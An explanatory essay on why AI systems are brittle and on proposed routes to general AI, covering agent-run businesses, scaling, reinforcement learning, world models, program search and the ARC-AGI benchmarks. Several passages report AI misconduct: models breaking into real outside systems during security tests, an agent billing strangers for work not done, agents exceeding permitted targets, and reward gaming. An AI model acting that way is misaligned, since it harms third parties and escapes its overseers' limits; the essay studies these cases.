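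Running a business is harder still, because nobody tells the agent what to do next. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real and simulated businesses, let three models start five companies each on November 30, 2026. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each company had $1,000, a bank account, a website, email and a browser. The agents worked without human help. They could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

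All 15 companies lost money. The averages below come from the company-by-company results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, so the ranking is a poor measure of business skill. The losses are also weak evidence of brittleness. Most new companies would lose money in their first 77 hours whoever ran them, and Andon Labs had no comparison group of human founders working under the same rules.

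Andon Labs put a Gemini agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days failed to order bread in time. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed these mistakes to the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. When old orders dropped out of the window, the agent could no longer take them into account.

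If Petersson is right, this is a weakness of the whole system, not just the model. A new manager would remember the gloves or look in the cupboard. An agent whose weights do not change as it works needs a harness that keeps a stock list and shows it at the right moment. The harness can also change results on other tests, including the ARC puzzles, so one agent's failure does not show what its model could do with a better harness.

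Simulations can hide such problems or reveal them. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes another Andon Labs test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and must deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Each model gets five runs, which allows fairer comparisons than a single week of real trading would. But the designers have to think of each disruption in advance. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a less obvious problem in real deployments, where agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making a profit, even when staff stepped in to help.

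### When the surroundings are not what the agent was told

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, and found no attempt to conceal it.

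The incidents fit the definition of brittleness fairly well, because the task stayed the same while the setting changed from a simulated network to a real one, and a competent security tester who saw signs of a real company would stop and ask. The statement "this is a simulation" may have been a shortcut. If it had been true in nearly all earlier exercises, a model could learn to rely on it and give too little weight to other evidence. A person who is told that an alarm is a drill can make the same mistake, though a professional whose work could harm strangers has a duty to check.

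Misalignment is a different fault, in which a model pursues goals or takes risks that its developers and users would not want. Better recognition of real systems would not fix this, because a model might recognise that a system could be real and still go ahead if it gives more weight to finishing the task.

A controlled test could help to separate the two. Researchers could build a sealed copy of the same situation and tell the model plainly that the systems belong to someone else and that it has no permission to enter them. If the model stops, its main problem was failing to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. If it continues, the problem is its willingness to enter systems without permission. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence they had and were reckless, which suggests that they both misjudged where they were and were too ready to act on a judgement that could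 have been wrong.

Other failures are easier to classify as mistakes or misconduct. The gloves in Stockholm cost money, but nothing suggests that the agent was trying to do anything other than keep the café well stocked. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a case closer to misconduct. The company gave each of seven agents $300 and a computer, and told it to make as much money as possible. When email providers blocked messages from the Qwen 3.8 agent, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. The agent had adapted to an unexpected obstacle, which a brittle system fails to do, but it had done so dishonestly.

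Greater flexibility can therefore make misalignment more harmful. Brittleness and misalignment need separate tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public release, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test doesn't show how Astra would act in situations unlike those tested, which is where KataGo's defences failed.

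## Proposed routes from brittle to general AI

Researchers disagree about what brittle AI lacks. Some think it needs more computing power and practice. Others would give it a small child's grasp of objects and people, a model of how the physical world behaves, explicit rules, or the ability to keep learning after release. These routes overlap, and several systems from 2026 combine them.

### Scale and reinforcement learning

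Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that designers should build as little of their own knowledge as possible into AI systems. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first program in what they know about the field, which helps until progress levels off. Eventually a simpler method that uses far more computing overtakes theirs. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game. Sutton says that two methods, search and learning, keep improving as computing gets cheaper. He does not mention Cyc, but it fits his account well.

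Scaling laws made the argument quantitative. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls as a power of its size:

L(N) ≈ (K / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of weights and K is a constant. The formula applies when there is enough training data. A model ten times larger has about 16% less loss, since 10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84. Halving the loss requires a model about 9,000 times larger. Similar formulas hold for the amount of training data and computation.

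These curves are regular enough that companies can use them to plan training runs, but they describe average loss on text like the training text. If one token in a million comes from messages in a rare cipher, a model could go from failing on all of them to reading them perfectly, and the average would barely change. A scaling law is therefore little help in predicting when a particular kind of brittleness will disappear.

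Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers targets particular skills more directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable subjects. The aim is to maximise the average reward:

J(θ) = average of r(x, y)

Here x is a problem, y is an answer written by the model with weights θ, and r is the mark that a checking program gives it. A common version works like this:

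1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. The checker gives each answer 1 or 0, for instance by running the code or comparing the result with a known solution.
3. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (Many versions rescale these numbers or penalise the model for drifting too far from where it started.) If all eight are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be ones it can sometimes solve. Nobody needs to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. When trying another approach or checking a step leads to more right answers, training makes those habits more common, and the result is a reasoning model.

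This route has the best record so far, including o1-preview's gains on rare tasks and the rapid growth in the length of tasks agents can complete.

The main worry is that the gains will be limited to tasks where a program can check the answer. All four of Sutton's fields have a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2025), a blog post that reprints Sutton's essay, the economist Brad DeLong asks how far the set of problems suited to search and learning extends. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected the model to do best in "verifiable domains" and to have many problems with open-ended work. METR's November results fit that prediction.

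Even a reward that can be checked automatically can be the wrong one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions by searching documents. Its answers are scored by how many words they share with a reference answer, so the wrong passage can be rewarded if enough words match. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker can prove that code does what its specification requires. The reward gave partial credit for code that compiled but failed the proof. The model's reward rose quickly, but the paper points out that this alone did not show that the model had become better at writing code that passes.

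Go is also an awkward example for Sutton, because KataGo used the self-play and search he recommends and still lost to the ring attack.

### Human-like ingredients

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, started from how little experience people need to learn a task. Their main example is Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo while avoiding hazards. After the equivalent of 924 hours of play, DeepMind's DQN, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. A later version reached 96% of the gamer's score but still needed far more play than a person does. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on video, practised for 15 to 20 minutes, and roughly matched or beat the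 professional.

People can also switch goals immediately. Someone who can play Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend only narrowly. DQN would have needed retraining for either goal, and Lake and colleagues expected that just changing the objects' colours would ruin its play.

They proposed several ingredients to explain the difference:

- **Intuitive physics.** Infants expect objects to persist and to be solid, so a new task does not require learning this again.
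- **Intuitive psychology.** A child who watches someone play can infer what the player wants, and so which objects are good or bad.
- **Causal models.** People explain what they see by what produced it, and can then work out what would happen if something changed.
- **Composition.** They build new ideas by combining parts they already know.
- **Learning to learn.** Experience with earlier tasks makes the next one quicker to learn.

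One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the gamer brought years of experience to Frostbite, while DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People never start from scratch, they argued, so a machine needs comparable prior knowledge to learn as quickly.

Lake and colleagues disagree with Sutton mainly about where prior knowledge should come from. Sutton wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and to build only methods that can discover such things. Lake and colleagues accept that a network could learn some of their proposed ingredients instead of having them built in, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Large language models have since learned much prior knowledge from text, which meets part of the demand for it without hand-built physics or psychology.

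#### An invented language

In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how people combine known parts in new ways. Anyone who learns the verb "skip" can immediately understand "skip backwards". *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested whether a network could learn to do this.

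They made up a language in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. Other words act on their neighbours. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" makes an alternating pattern, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" puts what follows it before what precedes it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. A learner who has understood all this can work out a longer instruction:

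wif blicket dax kiki lug → blue, green, red, green

"Wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green, and "kiki" then moves the blue from "lug" to the front.

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then followed ten new instructions. The network was a small transformer, the general design that language models use. It trained on 100,000 short tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules, so it could not succeed by memorizing what any word meant. For the test, the researchers froze its weights and included the 14 examples in its input.

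| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions followed correctly | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors from translating word by word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the researchers, who wanted to imitate people, mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The figures also come from the most systematic of ten training runs. The stronger result is that this network followed every instruction correctly when the researchers took its most probable answer each time instead of sampling. That is good evidence against the claim that an ordinary network cannot combine parts systematically.

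The method also worked on SCAN, a public test in which networks turn phrases such as "jump twice" into actions. When the training data contained "jump" only on its own, an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the new combinations wrong, while Lake and Baroni's method got 0.22% wrong. But their method failed every time on the part of SCAN that requires longer sequences than those in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test.

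Lake and Baroni explain that a network can handle new words and rules only if the task resembles those used in training. Practice at learning therefore moves the boundary of what a network can do, but the network is still brittle beyond it. People have limits too, but the experiment did not test whether they would fail as abruptly on the instructions the network got wrong.

### World models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models have no way to predict the effects of their actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), he proposed a design for machines that would learn more like people and animals. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. By June 2026 it had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

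LeCun's argument starts from the claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A Chinese overview of the field, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), describes a 2024 study that supports this view. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi trips. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, whereas a driver with a mental map would go round the obstacle.

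One proposed remedy is LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a compact description of the next video frame instead of every pixel. LeCun argues that most details in a video cannot be predicted. A network trained to predict every pixel in a video of a tree-lined road would waste computation on the movement of each leaf, when what matters is where the cars are going. JEPA can omit the leaves from its description.

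Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a simple version, with LeCun among the researchers. An encoder turns each video frame into a list of 192 numbers, z. A predictor takes the current list and the action a, and guesses the next list:

ẑₜ₊₁ = predictor(zₜ, aₜ)

The training objective is:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · R(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predictor's guess and the encoder's description of the next frame. Minimizing this term alone allows collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same description, so the predictor is always right but has learned nothing. R prevents this by measuring how far a batch of descriptions, Z, departs from a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. R is large when the descriptions are all the same. λ, usually 0.1, sets the weight of R.

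To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and predicts the results of many sequences of actions. It keeps the sequences that should end closest to the goal, tries variations on them and repeats the process. Then it carries out the first few actions, observes the result and plans again. It can pursue a goal it never trained on, which DQN could not do in Frostbite.

Maes and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks, including pushing a block into position and moving a cube with a robot arm. The system was small enough to train on a single graphics processor in a few hours, and it planned up to 48 times faster than a system built on a large pretrained image encoder. It beat that system at pushing the block but did slightly worse with the cube. Its worst result relative to its rivals was on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. When an object suddenly jumped to another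 place, the system's prediction error rose sharply. A sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This is encouraging because changes in appearance that leave the physics alone cause many brittle systems to fail.

Larger systems have worked on real robots. After training mostly on video and then on a modest amount of robot data, Meta's V-JEPA 2 could handle objects without task-specific training (*Vision-Predictor-Action*, 2026). It planned each action in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a method that generated pixels (*From Generation to Simulation*, 2026). In October 2026, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reported that a new version raised the success rate of earlier JEPAs from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

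Those are large improvements, but the new version still fails more than half of the long tasks. Maes and colleagues say that their system can plan only a short way ahead and needs training data that covers the situation well. Tech Times reports that a benchmark from LeCun's research circle found current world models brittle. The case for this route rests more on argument than on results, because no JEPA system has yet shown a range close to that of a language model.

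Parts of the argument are also open to challenge, including the claim that predicting visible detail is hopeless. In September 2026, World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released a model that generates images and video. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model keeps improving with more computing and can produce up to a minute of video that stays consistent in three dimensions. This weakens the claim, though it does not establish that the model can plan. In 蒋's article, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute raises the more basic problem that researchers have not agreed on what a world model should represent, or whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

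### Symbols combined with neural networks

Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, he and Ernest Davis gave the example of the relation "X is a sister of Y". Someone who understands it can apply it to any two people, including people they have never heard of, and so can a program that stores it as a rule. Marcus and Davis wrote that the networks of the GPT-3 era stored only rough approximations of such facts, which made exact reasoning unreliable. They did not propose going back to rules alone, and pointed out that AlphaGo had combined neural networks with an explicit search through possible moves.

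Program search is one way to combine the two. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. A program-search system builds short programs from basic operations such as "mirror", "move" and "recolour". It runs each program on the "before" grids and compares the results with the "after" grids.

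Several programs may fit the examples. One might be "mirror the shape, then turn it red", while another lists the colour of every square in each finished grid. The second also fits perfectly but is useless on a new grid, much like a network that has memorized its training data. Search systems therefore prefer short programs, for instance by minimising:

score = errors on the examples + length of the program

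Searching for the right program is difficult because the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. With 20 operations, there are 400 possible two-step programs, 3.2 million five-step programs and about ten trillion ten-step programs.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) wanted to see how far this approach could go without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, uses evolutionary search to improve human-readable programs, varying the better candidates and discarding the worse. Hand-written pattern detectors suggest promising operations, so the search doesn't have to try every possible operation.

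AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and a small fraction of a cent per puzzle. The third-placed entry of 2025 scored 12.64%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the competition, though on a different, private set of puzzles. Case and Danger report that combining AlexNot with the neural system that won in 2025 raised the score to 31.53%, better than either alone. Combining any two solvers that fail on different puzzles can improve the score, so the result is only modest evidence that symbols were what the neural system lacked.

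A stronger objection to hand-written operations is that they depend on knowing in advance which concepts a system will need. The designers of ARC chose puzzles that need only a few basic concepts, such as counting, movement and sameness, and AlexNot's detectors cover concepts of this kind. The builders of a system for a café or a hospital would have no such list and, like MYCIN's builders, would have to try to foresee what it would need. Case and Danger describe a second version that recovers equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business, but the building blocks of mathematics are also known in advance.

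A language model can remove some of this burden by writing the candidate programs in an ordinary programming language. Running each program shows whether it fits the examples. The best ARC systems of late 2026 work roughly this way, and they score far higher than AlexNot.

Marcus also found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI product, builds and uses symbolic models. The system keeps compact symbolic notes when it explores an unfamiliar game. In one game, it recorded the current level, which way a hub was pointing and the length of each mechanism. Marcus added that nobody outside the company knows how the system works, and that the key question is how robust this ability is.

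Sutton's supporters could cite the same result as support for their view. If Astra learned to write such notes through general training, symbols are useful but researchers did not have to build them in. If OpenAI added special machinery for them, Marcus has the better case. Until OpenAI explains how Astra works, its success supports the use of symbols but doesn't settle whether they should be built in or learned.

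### Learning after deployment

Most AI systems stop learning when their training ends. A language model keeps the same weights for every conversation, so it loses whatever drops out of its context window, as the café agent in Stockholm did with its old orders. Marcus and Davis wanted a system that would add what it learned to what it already knew, as a child does. On this view, a system with fixed weights will always be brittle in a changing world, because it cannot gain lasting skills from its failures.

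Updating the weights is risky, however, because training on new material tends to overwrite the old, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty for changing weights that had mattered before:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was to earlier tasks. Unimportant weights can move freely, while important ones are pulled back towards their old values. A larger λ reduces forgetting but leaves the network less room to learn.

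A system can also learn without changing its weights. Lake and Baroni's network did this when it worked out the meanings of new words from 14 examples. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that a network trained in a similar way learned rules better when the examples came in blocks, one rule at a time, than when they were mixed. People did too. Ordinary training usually works better with mixed examples, because learning from a later block can overwrite what was learned from an earlier one.

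Agents can retain what they learn during a task for longer by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that have to discover the rules of unfamiliar games. Each agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available after its context window fills up. The agents did not train their weights on the test games, yet the system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. Frieder credits many design and training choices for the result, so we cannot tell from the score how much the notes contributed.

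Notes work well for knowledge that a model can put into words or code, such as "this door opens with the blue key". They seem less suited to skills that come from practice, such as the chart design that Fable 5.1 got wrong for Epoch AI. A model also has to recognise when an old note applies, which many models failed to do in the car wash puzzle.

Some systems adjust themselves to each new task. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that adapts to each puzzle. This works because every puzzle comes with solved examples. A deployed agent seldom gets such clean feedback. If a café agent learned from every sale and complaint, it might learn a new shortcut as easily as a new skill, and its test results from before release would no longer describe the system in use.

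## Testing generality by speed of learning

A system that learns quickly can cope with changes its designers did not foresee, so one way to test generality is to give a system a new task and measure how much practice it needs. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). The ARC-AGI puzzles and games, which grew out of his paper, are now among the most closely watched tests in AI.

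### Skill and intelligence

Chollet argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as MYCIN's builders did, or supply almost unlimited practice, as KataGo got from playing itself. Either system may be helpless when the task changes. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into new skills. In simplified form:

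intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

- Skill is how well the system performs the task after practice.
- Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how much of a good solution is still missing from the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles every practice case.
- Priors, also from 0 to 1, are the share of a good solution that the system contained before it practised.
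- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice. Repeating something it has already absorbed adds nothing.

The full formula also weights each task by how much people value it and averages over the different courses of practice a system might go through.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill, which we can call 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.4 and the other 1.4:

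0.6 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1.2

0.6 / (0.1 + 1.4) = 0.4

On this task, the first system is three times as intelligent as the second, though a test of skill alone would give them equal scores. A program with the whole solution built in scores close to zero because it has nothing left to work out.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are "true", but this rule gets the next point wrong, because −0.1 is also "true". A learner that kept the first two points and copied the answer of the nearest one would get it right. The simplest rule is a shortcut here, like the ones image classifiers learn.

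Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, because Chollet measures everything except skill by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can find. He offered the definition as a guide for designing tests and did not claim it was the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this covers everything people mean by the word.

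Chollet also denied that human intelligence is general in any absolute sense. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He therefore wanted tests to use tasks that suit people. He also wanted them to rely only on "core knowledge" that people seem to be born with, because a test that required English or chess would reward whoever had studied them. Core knowledge covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which is close to Lake and colleagues' list of ingredients.

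### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 came out with the 2019 paper. Its puzzles have the same before-and-after format as the ARC-AGI-2 ones that AlexNot attempted. One pair in a public puzzle looks like this, with Y for yellow and dots for black:

```
Before      After

Y . Y       Y . Y . . . Y . Y
. . .       . . . . . . . . .
. Y .       . Y . . . . . Y .
            . . . . . . . . .
            . . . . . . . . .
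            . . . . . . . . .
            . . . Y . Y . . .
            . . . . . . . . .
            . . . . Y . . . .
```

The second grid is three times as wide and three times as tall as the first. It contains three copies of the original pattern, placed where the original has its three yellow squares. A solver might guess that the rule is to enlarge every square, but that would produce three solid yellow blocks. The rule is to replace each coloured square with a copy of the whole grid and each black square with an empty block. Other pairs use different colours and patterns, so the solver can check that yellow is not part of the rule. If the test grid has six coloured squares, the answer contains six copies.

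People spend an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). For years, computers could solve few of them. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

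ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complex. A puzzle may require several steps in order, or contain symbols whose meaning the solver must infer. People now needed about five minutes on average. The best score that year in the ARC Prize competition, where programs run offline on limited hardware, was 24%. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize had committed to running the Grand Prize until an efficient, open-source system reached 85%.

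Four teams passed that mark in the results of December 4, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% on the private puzzles. Frieder, whose agents write and test candidate programs, scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open language model of 176 billion weights. To fit the model on four modest graphics processors, Frieder removed some of its parts and stored many of the remaining weights at three bits each. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million weights and no previous training reached 35.69% on the same leaderboard.

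ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. It can press any of five keys, undo a move or click on a square, although some games allow only some of these actions. Nothing moves until the agent acts, so reflexes do not matter. The instructions for language models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They do not explain what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning.

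The agent has to find all this out by trying things. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried not to make the games resemble existing ones. They also rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts.

### Counting actions

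An agent could eventually win many games by trying everything, so the score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few actions it needs compared with people meeting the game for the first time. Thinking, writing notes and running programs do not count as actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rules. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took, then for each level the agent completes:

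level score = min[ 1.15, (h / a)² ]

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would earn 1%. (The equation in the technical report applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, but its text agrees with the current rules that 115% is the maximum.) Later levels count for more. With S for the level score and the level number l as the weight:

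game score = min[ Σ l over completed levels / Σ l over all levels, Σ l·S / Σ l over all levels ]

The overall score is the average across games. In this made-up game of five levels, the agent gets stuck on the last one:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (limited from 1.44) |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
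| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 |

(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1.00 + 3 × 1.15 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 8.26 / 15 ≈ 55%

The agent completed four levels, so it could score at most 10/15, or about 67%, however quickly it played them. The same total can come from quite different performances. An agent that finishes every level with about a quarter more actions than the baseline scores roughly 63%, and so does one that matches the baseline on most levels and fails some of the late ones.

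The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would finish them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who got stuck do not affect it. At launch the baseline was stricter, based on the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder explained at the time. OpenAI later estimated from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average newcomer achieves.

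### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest of four leading models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, reports two results for the model on the games reserved for testing commercial models. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The 96% figure must come from a run with the adapter, because an agent that did so well on nearly every level could not have scored as low as 62.7%.

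GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on November 18. The later figures in this table come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure reported |

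The top score was lower in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, which used its own private games and allowed no internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed. Entries had to run on a single graphics processor for nine hours, so hardware probably explains part of the gap.

### What the harness contributes

The difference between the two columns started an argument about whose ability the test measures. OpenAI had raised the issue before Astra appeared. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, which could finish a Pokémon game, did so badly on simple grids, and found two causes in the official harness.

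First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief comments on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A full board has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the record could hold about 42 boards, but a long level might take 50 moves or more.

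OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of deleting it, a method called "compaction". On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Both scores come from the same model on the same games, so the rise is good evidence that the harness had been limiting its performance. Neither score is comparable with the official 7.8%, because the public games are easier.

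ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. Thinking longer helps a model that has to reconstruct its understanding at each move, but adds little if the model remembers it.

On one reading, it is fair to count memory as part of the system. People keep their train of thought from one move to the next, and nobody would erase it to test them. OpenAI's commercial products also run with both settings on, so a test with the settings off doesn't measure the product people use.

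The other reading is that the surrounding software supplies some of the ability, as Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize originally took a similar position. Its technical report says that a future AGI should not need outside help designed for the task, and that the test should not reward the human intelligence that went into a harness. To illustrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

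An experiment in the report supports the worry about harnesses built around particular games. Researchers designed harnesses using three public games and then tested them on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness had added strategies that suited some games but did not carry over to others.

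It is not always obvious whether a harness is general. Symbolica built one in which a coordinating model delegates to helpers that report back in short summaries. lairv, who started the forum thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, relayed there the company's statement that the harness was not specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was entirely specific to ARC and told readers to look at its prompts.

Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, describes research that compared two other specialised harnesses, Schema and WorldModeler, with a much plainer design. The plain design saves a log of everything that happens and retrieves only the parts the model needs. It scored similarly on ARC-AGI-3 while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. Strands Agents has an interest in this result because its own product uses the log. If the result holds up, much of what an elaborate harness contributes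 may be memory that a simpler one could supply. Alexis Fox, who worked on the Duke harness, and colleagues won the 2026 competition's paper prize for a related idea, which was to give the model a complete history that it can search with code.

The memory reading is stronger for the provider adapter, since ARC Prize's description of it doesn't refer to the games. Losing the reasoning behind every move would hamper a person too, so the 37-point difference for GPT-6 Astra is not clear evidence of brittleness. The software reading is more convincing for harnesses that contain strategies for ARC. A useful check would be to run the harness unchanged on an unfamiliar task that doesn't involve grids.

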